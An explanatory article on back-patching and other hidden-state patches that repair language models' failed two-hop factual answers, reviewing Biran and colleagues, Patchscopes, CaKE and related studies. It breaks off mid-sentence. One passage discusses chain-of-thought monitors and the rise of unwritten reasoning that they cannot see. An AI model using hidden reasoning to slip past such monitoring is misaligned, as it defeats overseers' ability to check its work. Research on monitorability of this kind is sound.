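# Back-patching: repairing failed two-hop answers by copying hidden states inside a language model

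## Two-hop questions and what it means to patch a hidden state

A two-hop question requires chaining two facts, as in the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a language model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the question never names, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Models often get both facts right when asked about them separately but still get the two-hop question wrong when they must answer immediately, without first writing out intermediate steps. Copying part of the model's internal state from one place to another during a second run corrects some of these wrong answers.

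The example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, and so does most of the notation. They treat a fact as a triplet: an entity, a relation, and the entity to which the relation leads. The Imagine question joins two of them:

- (e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
- (e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

The starting entity is called e1, the bridge entity e2, and the answer entity e3. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

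A language model processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first-hop position, t1, is the last token of the starting entity, "Imagine". The last position, t2, is the final token of the prompt, "is", from which the model predicts its answer. By t1 the model has processed "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", which is the whole question except for the verb, so that position could hold the bridge entity or, in principle, even the answer.

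### Which wrong answers count

A model may fail to answer "Yoko Ono" because it never learned who performed "Imagine". To rule out missing knowledge, researchers test each hop separately with the prompts "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". If the model gets both right but the two-hop question wrong, the error is a composition failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the idea to Press and colleagues, who in 2023 called this shortfall the compositionality gap.

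Correct answers also need checking, because a model can take a shortcut and answer Yoko Ono without identifying Lennon as the performer. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" may have appeared together so often in the training data that the model links them directly, or the model may just guess a famous spouse. Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. If a model still answered Yoko Ono to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is", they excluded the question for that model. The screen removed about one question in eight for LLaMA 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

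They drew between 202 and 595 composition failures per model from the remaining cases. They sampled at most 50 for each type of bridge entity, so these counts don't measure how often the models fail.

Deleting words catches only the shortcuts that still work without those words. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, went further and excluded questions whose starting and answer entities might have appeared together in the training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, which could not have been in their earlier training data. The models failed to compose two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. This test is cleaner, but it may measure something slightly different, because a fact learned in brief extra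 training may not be stored in the network the same way as an older one.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The models in Biran and colleagues' experiments have between 32 and 80 of them. The vector at position *i* after layer *l* is a hidden state, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, write as $h_i^l$. In outline, each layer adds two updates to what it receives:

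$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on position *i* alone. The term $a$ comes from attention, which uses the previous layer's states at position *i* and earlier positions. If the model works out "John Lennon" at t1, that result can reach t2 only through attention, because nothing else moves information between positions.

Biran and colleagues tested whether information moves from t1 to t2 by stopping t2 from attending to t1 over seven layers at a time and checking whether the model's output changed. Together, this test and two ways of reading the hidden states directly showed signs of a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. When the model had answered incorrectly, any change in the generated text counted, which is a weak criterion.

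Information in such a model can only move up through the layers and rightward along the prompt. Suppose the state at t1 first encodes John Lennon after layer 20 of 32. Attention in layer 21 can pass this on to t2, which leaves the rest of layer 21 and the eleven layers above it to find his spouse. If the weights that store the fact of Lennon's marriage are only in layer 12, they can't help, because layer 12 has already run at both positions and won't run again during the same pass.

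Writing out the steps avoids the problem. When a model writes "John Lennon" in a chain of thought, the name enters the first layer as new tokens and passes through every layer again. A looped transformer makes a similar second pass without writing anything. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that sends its hidden states through the same 22 layers twice, so that layer 1 processes layer 22's output.

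### Record, overwrite, continue

Patching is an intervention from outside. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records one hidden state, $h_i^l$. Then comes a second run, on the same prompt or a different one. The model computes as usual up to a chosen layer *l\**, where the experimenter overwrites the state at a chosen position *i\** with the recorded vector:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{l^*} \leftarrow h_i^{l}$$

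The run then continues from there. The source layer is *l* and the target layer is *l\**. The patch changes the hidden states above the target layer at position *i\** and, through attention, at the positions that follow. It does not change the model's weights, anything below the target layer, or any position to the left of *i\**.

The source and target of a patch can differ in prompt, position and layer. In a back-patch, the prompt and position stay the same, and the target layer is below the source layer. Biran and colleagues tried this to repair the composition failures they studied. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a different kind of patch to correct multi-step errors. Their general scheme also lets the experimenter transform the vector before inserting it, or insert it into a different model.

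A patched state is one the model would not have produced at that point. Layer 5 normally receives the output of layer 4, and a vector from layer 25 may be unlike any input layer 5 received in training. This mismatch alone will probably change the output somewhat. A control patch, which repeats the intervention with an unrelated hidden state, measures the size of this effect.

### Reading an entity out of a hidden state

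A hidden state $h$ is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they represent John Lennon. The logit lens is an established way to interpret a hidden state by treating it as if it were the last layer's output. The experimenter computes $\text{softmax}(W_U h)$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final states into token scores, and looks at which tokens rank highest. The method yields only single tokens and works poorly on early layers.

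Patchscopes uses a model to describe its own hidden states in words. To decode the state at t1 in the Imagine prompt, Biran and colleagues recorded it and then ran the model on a second prompt. This prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each followed by a short description, and ends with "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue the text. The pattern of the list leads the model to name and describe whatever the state encodes. The decoding has succeeded if the generated text mentions John Lennon.

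Biran and colleagues used a generous criterion: they paired every source layer with every target layer, sampled three continuations for each pair, and counted the bridge entity as decoded if any one attempt succeeded. In a 32-layer model, this gives roughly 3,000 attempts per question. Even so, they decoded the bridge entity at t1 in only 41% to 78% of cases, across six models and both right and wrong answers.

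The second prompt contains neither the song nor the question, so when a hit occurs, the information that pointed to Lennon must have come from the patched vector. But the vector need not have encoded "Lennon" itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch can add information of their own, and a state that encodes something like "performer of Imagine" might be resolved to John Lennon only during the second run. A hit also does not show that the original run used the entity. Biran and colleagues could still decode the correct answer entity from t2 for 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The decoding cannot show whether the first run had computed the answer but output another, or the second run completed a computation that the first had left unfinished.

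A miss is even weaker evidence. A model that correctly answers "Yoko Ono" produces that answer from the state at t2, so the answer must be recoverable from that position. Yet Patchscopes found the answer entity there for only 71% to 86% of correctly answered questions, so it can miss an entity that is present.

The logit lens can do far worse. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a test on 1,302 facts linking a work to its author, all of which Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. At the end of a prompt such as "Imagine was written by", the lens placed the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. At the bridge position of "The person who wrote Imagine died in", it did so for at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. The same model still answered 27% of 758 two-hop questions correctly. It may have used shortcuts to answer them. If it didn't, it carries the author in a form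 that the lens cannot read, and failing to find the author at the bridge position is very weak evidence that the model hasn't identified them.

### How often models answer without written steps

A common safeguard for AI systems is a monitor that reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought. Unwritten reasoning matters to people who oversee these systems because it doesn't appear in the chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working, while the best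 earlier model managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

Scores on two-hop questions are more uneven. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often models fail to combine facts, because it kept a question only if the model answered each of its single facts correctly. With reasoning switched off, recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of two-hop Wikidata questions correctly, so they failed to combine the facts in the other 36% to 63%. On questions with four or more hops, they answered at most 12% correctly.

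When Detkov and colleagues instead put the facts in the prompt, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains, all three models scored 100% at two hops. But two-step tasks can be hard even when a model doesn't have to recall any facts from its weights. Given a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of links, the same models named a node exactly two steps from a starting point only 9% to 40% of the time.

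In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested commercial models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The Gemini figure is less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning, and the workaround used to suppress it may have let some through. Accuracy also depends heavily on how well known the facts are, with Opus 4 getting 52% right on a more familiar subset.

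Both of the higher scores came from prompts with filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%. Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute in but no more layers, so they do not lengthen the sequence of steps it can perform.

Small models still answer two-hop questions poorly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, had to find a person's birth year by way of a second person. They recalled single birth years almost perfectly, but on the two-hop version most stayed near random guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50% accuracy.

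In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts by hand and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. To answer one prompt, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got it right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Subramani puts Astra's limit at around four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but the gap is clear, and Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers because the questions were new.

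The reason Astra is so much better is not settled. Press reports in September 2026 described Astra as a looped transformer, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Raschka wrote. Raschka thought it highly likely but credited the model's overall quality mainly to better training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that unwritten reasoning improves with better pretraining and with some changes of architecture, so both explanations remain possible. Subramani leans towards the loop, arguing that a second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers.

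## The view that the first hop is resolved too late, and the back-patching experiment

Subramani suggests that a looped model does better because it gets another chance to use the facts in its early layers. Biran and colleagues had given a similar account of ordinary transformers in 2024. In their account, a model that fails the Imagine question does identify John Lennon, but too late, after the layers that could have supplied his wife's name have already run. That point need not be near the top of the network.

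### From Imagine to Yoko Ono in one pass

Biran and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a two-hop question sets off the same kind of fact retrieval twice. If it does, the two results should appear in the hidden states one after the other, and the layers where they first appear should indicate where each retrieval happens. For LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the averages for correctly answered questions come out in the expected order:

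- Patchscopes first decodes the bridge entity at t1 around layer 9.
- The first sign of information moving from t1 to t2 comes around layer 13.
- Patchscopes first decodes the answer entity at t2 around layer 16.
- Around layer 25, the feed-forward updates at t2 first rank the model's eventual output token highest.

In outline, early layers identify Lennon at the first-hop position, middle layers move the result to the last position, and later layers retrieve his spouse there. Each average covers only the questions where the method found something, which was 56% for the bridge entity and 33% for the feed-forward updates, so the path combines results from partly different sets of questions.

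The order in which the entities become decodable at t2 fits this path less well. If the model copies Lennon to t2 and then looks up his spouse, Lennon should be decodable there before Ono is. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge entity is decodable about one layer before the answer on average. In the other three Llama models, the answer comes first on average, by more than four layers in LLaMA 3 70B. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't refute the path, but the evidence for its second half is weaker than for its first. Biran and colleagues expect that models also use other paths, and they don't trace how the relation "spouse" enters the computation.

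### Why the second fact may be out of reach

If the path is right, the two retrievals happen in different layers, which have different weights. When the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name enters at the first layer, so any layer that stores the fact of his marriage can supply the answer. In the two-hop question, the fact must be stored in a layer after the one where the representation of Lennon forms, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it is. This would explain how a model can answer both single-hop questions correctly and still fail the combined one.

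Experiments on small models, where researchers control all of the training data, show that this can happen. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, along with many two-hop questions that drew on only 95% of the facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but had never answered more than 9% of new two-hop questions correctly, even those built from the 95%. After roughly fifty times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It scored zero on questions built from the 5%, even after two million steps.

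To find out why, the researchers replaced individual hidden states and checked whether the output changed. The layers up to layer 5 retrieved the first hop. The layers above it retrieved the second hop from a second copy of the facts that the model had built there during the long training. Training encouraged the model to copy only the facts that the training questions used as a second hop. The questions had never used the 5% of facts that way, so the upper layers had no copy of them to retrieve.

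In a second task in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, the model had to say which of two entities was younger. This also takes two facts, but this time the model succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own. Neither age depends on the other, so the model could retrieve both at once in the lower layers and needed no second copy. This suggests that the difficulty comes from having to do one retrieval after another rather than from needing two facts.

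*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used nearly the same set-up but tested the hops separately. As the view predicts, the model eventually learned to answer many of the questions when the first hop was a fact it had seen only on its own, but accuracy stayed near chance when the second hop was such a fact.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also argues that when a model learns a single fact, the lower layers already produce the answer, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output token and get no practice at looking answers up. In line with this, a linear formula predicted the final hidden state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

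The remedy was to make the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so the model in effect ran the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second hop was a fact seen on its own, and to 84% when both hops were such facts. In a version of the task that used sentences based on Wikidata, the same kind of model reached 79% and 66%, respectively. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* had also found that sharing weights between layers helped.

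Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used the size a model needs for a task to estimate how many times it has to store each fact, since larger transformers can store more facts. Their estimates were consistent with two copies of each fact when a model answers two-hop questions directly, and one copy when it uses a chain of thought. They found no evidence of the duplicates when they looked for them with supervised probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of hidden states.

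The first hop can be recognising what is in a picture instead of retrieving a fact. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied this case in multimodal models, which here take both images and text. In LLaVA-type models, a reliable representation of the pictured entity emerges only in the middle to late layers, after the early layers that hold facts about it. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B represent the entity well from the start, so not all multimodal models have this problem.

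### Feeding a late state to an early layer

Biran and colleagues tested their view by intervening on the model, because outside researchers can't sort everything LLaMA 3 has learned into facts that did and did not serve as a second hop during training. Early layers must hold some facts, because they retrieve the first hop. If an answer is wrong because the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that hold his marriage, moving the late hidden state back to an early layer should sometimes produce the right answer. For each back-patch, they recorded the state at t1 or t2 after source layer *l* and wrote it into a lower target layer *l\** at the same position in a second run. The model then generated text by greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring next token.

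In a model with 32 layers, a back-patch might use source layer 14 and target layer 6. In the first run, layers 1 to 14 produce the state to record. In the second run, this state replaces the output of layer 6, and layers 7 to 32 process it. The computation that produces the final state at that position therefore goes through layers 7 to 14 twice, for a total of 14 + 26 = 40 layers instead of 32. In general, a back-patch adds *l* − *l\** layers. Layers 1 to 6 do not process the recorded state, so this patch still cannot retrieve a fact stored in layer 5.

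A patch at t1 affects t1 and t2 differently. Suppose that Lennon is first represented at t1 after layer 14. Normally, that information is available to t2 from layer 15 onwards. With the patch, it is available from layer 7 onwards, which leaves eight more layers for retrieving his spouse at t2, although no layer runs twice there. At t1, layers 7 to 14 run a second time. Because the words "The spouse of" come before t1, this second run might even retrieve Yoko Ono there.

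A patch at t2 changes nothing at t1. Layers 7 to 14 process the last position a second time, starting from a state that may already encode Lennon, and they can read from t1 again.

The choice of layers makes a large difference, and Biran and colleagues had no rule for making it. They searched over pairs of source and target layers, separately for each position, and counted a failure as repaired if any pair led to the right answer. For *N* failures,

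$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some pair } l^* < l \text{ gives the correct } e_3 \text{ for question } q\right]$$

A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has more than 3,000. Identifying the successful pair requires knowing the correct answer, so the repair rate is an upper bound for any rule that chooses one pair per question.

### How many failures the patches repaired

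Biran and colleagues applied the patches to composition failures from their Wikidata questions, after screening the questions for shortcuts. They had chosen bridge entities of certain types with the most Wikidata statements, which favours well-documented people, places and works. They wrote the sentence template for each relation by hand. They used samples of 351 failures for LLaMA 2 7B, 413 for LLaMA 2 13B, 371 for LLaMA 3 8B and 595 for LLaMA 3 70B. They also tested two Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI.

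| Model | Repaired by a patch at the first-hop position (t1) | Repaired by a patch at the last position (t2) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues report repairs in "up to 66%" of previously incorrect cases in their published abstract. That is the highest of the twelve figures in the table, and it comes from Pythia 6.9B. An earlier version of the paper covered only the Llama models, and its abstract gave 57%. A more representative figure is between a third and a half, the share of failures that at least one back-patch repairs in a typical Llama model of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

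For every question that a model had already answered correctly, back-patching between at least one pair of layers also gave the right answer. The paper's table reports this as 100%, which doesn't mean that back-patching is harmless, since using other pairs may have changed the same answers to wrong ones.

In all four Llama models, the patch at t2 repaired more failures than the patch at t1. Biran and colleagues suggest that most failures may therefore arise in the stages at the last position. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference is 3 questions out of 595 in LLaMA 3 70B and 5 out of 351 in LLaMA 2 7B. Only LLaMA 3 8B shows a sizeable difference, of 31 questions out of 371, and in both Pythia models the patch at t1 repaired more failures.

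Comparing models of different depths doesn't help much either. LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, has the highest repair rate of the Llama models, though one might expect back-patching to help it least if failures came simply from having too few layers. But it also has about six times as many layer pairs to try as the 32-layer models, and that alone could raise the rate.

The experiment's main gap is that it had no control patch. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) repeated the patch at the last position and added a control. The patch beat the control by at most nine percentage points, and the best pair of layers changed from run to run.

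### Which layers work

Biran and colleagues plotted the successful patches on a grid, with source layers on one axis and target layers on the other. The main example is LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers. The colour of each cell shows that layer pair's share of all successful patches. A question that many pairs can repair therefore counts more than one that only one pair can repair, and the plots don't show how likely a particular pair is to work.

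At t1, most successful patches have a low source layer. A target must lie below its source, so these patches move the hidden state down only a few layers, such as from layer 10 to layer 4. High target layers never work. Biran and colleagues explain that the first hop happens in the lower layers, so repeating them gives the model a better chance of completing it. A patch into a high layer leaves too few layers to finish the path.

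This explanation is reasonable, but it describes a first hop that needed more work, which is slightly different from one that finished too late. If Lennon had appeared at t1 only in the upper half of the network, the useful source layers should have been there too. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes first decodes the bridge entity at t1 around layer 7 even for wrong answers, which is not late in a network of 40 layers.

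The map for t2 supports the view better. The successful patches copy from high layers to low ones, for example from layer 30 to layer 5. That patch adds 25 layers of computation, because layers 6 to 30 run a second time at the last position. If the fact of Lennon's marriage is only in the lower layers, such a patch should reach it. Biran and colleagues offer this explanation and a simpler one, that the model has more layers in which to resolve the second hop. A third possibility is that a state from such a high layer already encodes the answer, since Patchscopes could decode the right answer from t2 in many of the failures.

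### From repairs to a limit of depth

Biran and colleagues conclude that the later layers sometimes lack a function that the earlier ones have. The model answered both single-hop questions, so it has the facts. A second run through some of the same layers, with the same weights and prompt, produces the right answer. The first run must therefore have lacked a chance to use those layers again, which a transformer can't do within a single pass. Biran and colleagues write that this "could point to an inherent limitation of the transformer architecture", in which the model runs out of layers.

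"Resolved too late" could describe three different problems, each needing a different fix. The model may have too few layers left after it identifies Lennon, in which case extra layers on top should help. It may have enough layers left, but none that hold the fact of his marriage. Extra layers would then help only if training put the fact into them, whereas running the lower layers again would help without further training. Or attention may move information from t1 to t2 before the first hop is complete, in which case the problem is the timing of the transfer. A back-patch adds layers, runs the lower ones again and changes what t2 can read, all at once, so a successful repair is compatible with any of the three.

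A literal shortage of layers is least plausible for the largest model. When LLaMA 3 70B answers wrongly, Patchscopes first decodes the bridge entity at t1 around layer 29 on average, which leaves about 50 layers. For this model, the view that the first hop is resolved too late must depend on what those remaining layers contain.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested that idea with invented facts. If the model fails because the second fact is stored in too early a layer, then forcing first-hop facts into earlier layers and second-hop facts into later ones should fix the problem, but the model still failed to combine the facts. This is the strongest evidence against the simple version of the view, in which a fact only has to be in the right layer.

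Experiments on small models in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggest a reason. Besides sharing weights between layers, the researchers tried training only the upper layers, using single facts presented as pairs of hidden states instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the models had failed. So an upper layer may have to hold the fact that Lennon married Ono and also learn to retrieve it from the hidden state that represents Lennon at that depth. Ordinary training on single facts doesn't teach that retrieval.

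The same difficulty applies in the other direction, when a back-patch inserts a late state into an early layer. In the small model with ordinary training, an entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with its state at layer 1, where 1 would mean that the two vectors point the same way. In the model with shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. If large models are like the small one with ordinary training in this respect, a back-patch gives their early layers an unfamiliar kind of input. Some repairs may fail for that reason even where the view is correct, and the repair rate would then understate how many answers were wrong because the first hop came too late.

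*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) accepts that back-patching works but explains it differently. On this account, back-patching compensates for weak recall in the shallow layers, making the model more likely to recall the answer at all. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applied back-patching to models that process images. In these models, the hidden states for parts of an image resemble those for text only in later layers. Copying these late states back into earlier layers made the models more accurate on visual tasks. The study also back-patched text prompts to control for the effect of extra computation.

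Biran and colleagues write that back-patching is "not a practical inference method" because only some of the patches give the right answer. They say it could become practical if there were an efficient way to choose the layers in advance, but even then they expect chain of thought to be far more effective for anyone who only wants correct answers. *Back Attention* (2025) avoids the choice of layers by permanently adding an attention mechanism that lets lower layers use the hidden states of higher ones. With this addition, a one-layer transformer matched the accuracy of a two-layer one, and four existing language models became more accurate across five datasets.

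## The view that the bridge entity is present but in the wrong place or form

A model could identify John Lennon early enough to leave plenty of layers for the second hop and still fail to name his wife. To retrieve her name, it needs Lennon as the subject of the second fact, but in the two-hop question it has only a hidden state at t1 to represent him. That state may never reach the position where the model looks up the spouse, or it may arrive in a form that the layers there can't use. If so, the right repair is to put the bridge entity where the subject of the second fact would normally be.

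### Putting the bridge entity where its name would go

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA. They call the repair a chain-of-thought Patchscope. Like a written chain of thought, it feeds the result of the first step into the second, but it does so with a hidden state instead of words. Their example is the query "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", where the bridge entity is Microsoft and the answer is Satya Nadella. The repair has four steps:

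1. Split the query into "The current CEO of" and "the company that created Visual Basic Script".
2. Run the model on the description of the company alone, and record the hidden state at its last token after some source layer. If the model has identified the company, this state should represent Microsoft.
3. Run the model on "The current CEO of" alone. At some target layer, overwrite the state at the last token, "of", with the recorded one.
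4. Let the model generate up to 20 tokens, and check whether they include "Satya Nadella".

An equivalent version keeps the full query in both runs and masks attention so that neither part can draw on the other.

Separating the hops into two runs makes a success easier to interpret than a successful back-patch. The first run's input doesn't mention a CEO, so nothing prompts the model to retrieve one, and the second retrieval must happen in the second run. The second run's input doesn't mention Visual Basic, so the information identifying Microsoft can only come from the patched state. In the Imagine question, by contrast, a state back-patched at t1 may already encode the final answer, Yoko Ono.

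### What the 46 queries show

Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-hop queries from an existing collection of single facts and kept the 46 for which Vicuna completed both single-hop prompts correctly. This sample is small and covers only eight pairs of relations. In 33 of the 46 queries, the starting point is a food and the question is about its country of origin, such as that country's capital or currency.

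Vicuna 13B answered 19.57% of the queries correctly without help, 35.71% when the instruction "Let's think step by step" preceded the query, and 50% with the patch. A patched query counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers produced the answer, and the model's 40 layers give 1,600 pairs.

The 50% is the share of all 46 queries that Vicuna answered correctly with the patch, not the share of failures that the patch repaired. Vicuna had to know both facts for a query to be included, but it answered nine of the queries correctly without the patch, which leaves 37 composition failures. With the patch it gave 23 right answers, so the patch repaired 14 of the 37 failures (38%) if it preserved all nine answers that were already right, and 23 (62%) if it preserved none. The true figure is probably near 38%, since a search over so many layer pairs will usually find one that keeps a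 right answer right. In that case, the patch did about as well as the back-patches that Biran and colleagues applied to the smaller Llama models.

The comparison with chain of thought is weak because twenty tokens leave little room to write out an intermediate step and then the answer. A score of 35.71% is also impossible with 46 queries, since 16 correct answers would give 34.78% and 17 would give 36.96%. It matches 15 out of 42 or 10 out of 28, so the chain-of-thought test probably used fewer queries, though the paper doesn't explain this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to chain of thought, and note that they relied on knowing how the queries were built.

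The target layer mattered more than the source layer. Patches from most source layers worked best when the target was between layers 6 and 16. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that by the later layers, the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and moved the result to the last position, so a subject patched into those layers can no longer affect the retrieval.

A second possible reason is that patching a late layer leaves the original token's states unchanged in all the layers below. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the state for "Paris Hilton" over an "x" at layer 5 or 6, Vicuna described a socialite. With the patch at layer 7 or later, it described "x" as a placeholder. Tokens generated after the patch can still attend to the lower-layer states at the patched position, which come from the "x". In the CEO query, the leftover token would be "of".

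These results can't fully establish whether the bridge entity is in the wrong place or comes too late. Patches did better on average when the target layer was no higher than the source layer. Such a patch moves the state to a new position and usually gives it more layers to pass through, so either change could explain the repair.

### Two kinds of failure, and a repair for each

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *CaKE* by moving states between layers and between positions on the same set of failures. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the questions from Biran and colleagues.

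Yao and colleagues divided composition failures by whether the model could use the same bridge entity in another two-hop question. Suppose a model fails the Imagine question but correctly completes "The spouse of the author of In His Own Write is", which also leads through Lennon. They call this failure "inconsistent". If the model fails with every description of Lennon in the dataset, the failure is "incorrect". They collected 1,032 inconsistent and 1,240 incorrect failures for LLaMA 3 8B, and 252 inconsistent and 275 incorrect failures for Qwen2.5 7B.

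They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity, the second relation ("spouse") and the answer. The table gives the share of questions in which they found each one.

| What Patchscopes decoded | LLaMA 3 8B: right answers | LLaMA 3 8B: inconsistent | LLaMA 3 8B: incorrect | Qwen2.5 7B: right answers | Qwen2.5 7B: inconsistent | Qwen2.5 7B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity at t1 | 63% | 75% | 49% | 71% | 74% | 47% |
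| Bridge entity at t2 | 68% | 60% | 18% | 53% | 64% | 19% |
| Second relation at t2 | 67% | 49% | 28% | 76% | 75% | 45% |
| Answer entity at t2 | 57% | 23% | 18% | 71% | 39% | 25% |

In the inconsistent failures, the bridge entity is about as easy to find at both positions as when the model answers correctly, but the answer is missing. Lennon seems to have reached the last position, but the model has not used that information to retrieve Ono. In the incorrect failures, the bridge entity is often present at t1 but rarely at t2, and in LLaMA 3 8B it also tends to appear at t2 at a much later layer than usual.

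Yao and colleagues tried three repairs: back-patching at t1, back-patching at t2, and a cross-position patch that copies the state from t1 to t2. They report high success rates for all three. Back-patching worked better on the inconsistent failures, while copying from t1 to t2 usually worked better on the incorrect ones.

They attribute the two kinds of failure to breakdowns at different points. In an incorrect failure, attention doesn't carry the bridge entity to the last position, and the cross-position patch carries it there instead. In an inconsistent failure, the bridge entity arrives, but its signal is too weak to trigger the second retrieval, and back-patching strengthens the signal.

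The first half of this explanation fits the table well, but not perfectly. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at t1 in fewer than half of the failures, so the first hop may often be weak as well. The second relation is also frequently missing at t2, and copying from t1 might supply that too, because the state at t1 comes after "The spouse of". Yao and colleagues did not mask the two parts of the question from each other, so a successful copy doesn't show that the bridge entity alone corrected the answer.

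The second half has less support. A back-patch runs some of the layers again, which doesn't directly strengthen a signal, and Yao and colleagues don't report measuring the signal's strength before and after. If Lennon reached t2 in a form that the upper layers couldn't use, another pass through the lower layers might change the form, and the results would look the same.

In these cases, the model retrieves the fact of Lennon's marriage through one description of him but not through another. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view that the first hop finishes too late. If the fact were stored only in layers that come too early, the model should fail with every description of Lennon. Timing can still explain the inconsistency if the model identifies Lennon at a later layer when it processes the question it gets wrong.

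### When an entity as an answer differs from the same entity as a subject

A model that completes "The performer of Imagine is" needs a final state that gives a high score to "John Lennon". To complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", it uses the words "John Lennon" to retrieve another name. It can learn both tasks without representing Lennon the same way in each.

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this in a small GPT-2 model trained on invented facts. Each first-hop fact has the form (*a*, *r*₁) → *b* and each second-hop fact the form (*b*, *r*₂) → *c*, so the two-hop question is (*a*, *r*₁, *r*₂) → *c*. They ran the model on (*a*, *r*₁), recorded the hidden state from which it predicts *b*, and wrote this state into the position of *b* in the prompt (*b*, *r*₂).

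This is nearly the same operation as the chain-of-thought Patchscope. If the model treated the state like the input *b*, it should have produced *c*. The model failed completely with bridge entities that had not been part of a two-hop question in training. The patch had put the state where a subject belongs, so the problem for this model was the state's form rather than its place.

Lin and colleagues then added training examples, which they call the identity bridge, in which the model receives *b* and must output *b*. They trained small models built in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma on these examples and the single facts, but on no two-hop questions. The models answered nearly all two-hop questions when the task had only one first-hop relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity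 examples, accuracy closely followed the share left intact, which is good evidence that these examples caused the improvement.

But the fix may not work by giving the model a usable subject. It also works in a one-layer model that has no second step at all. That model adds up one vector for each input token and converts the sum into a score for each possible output:

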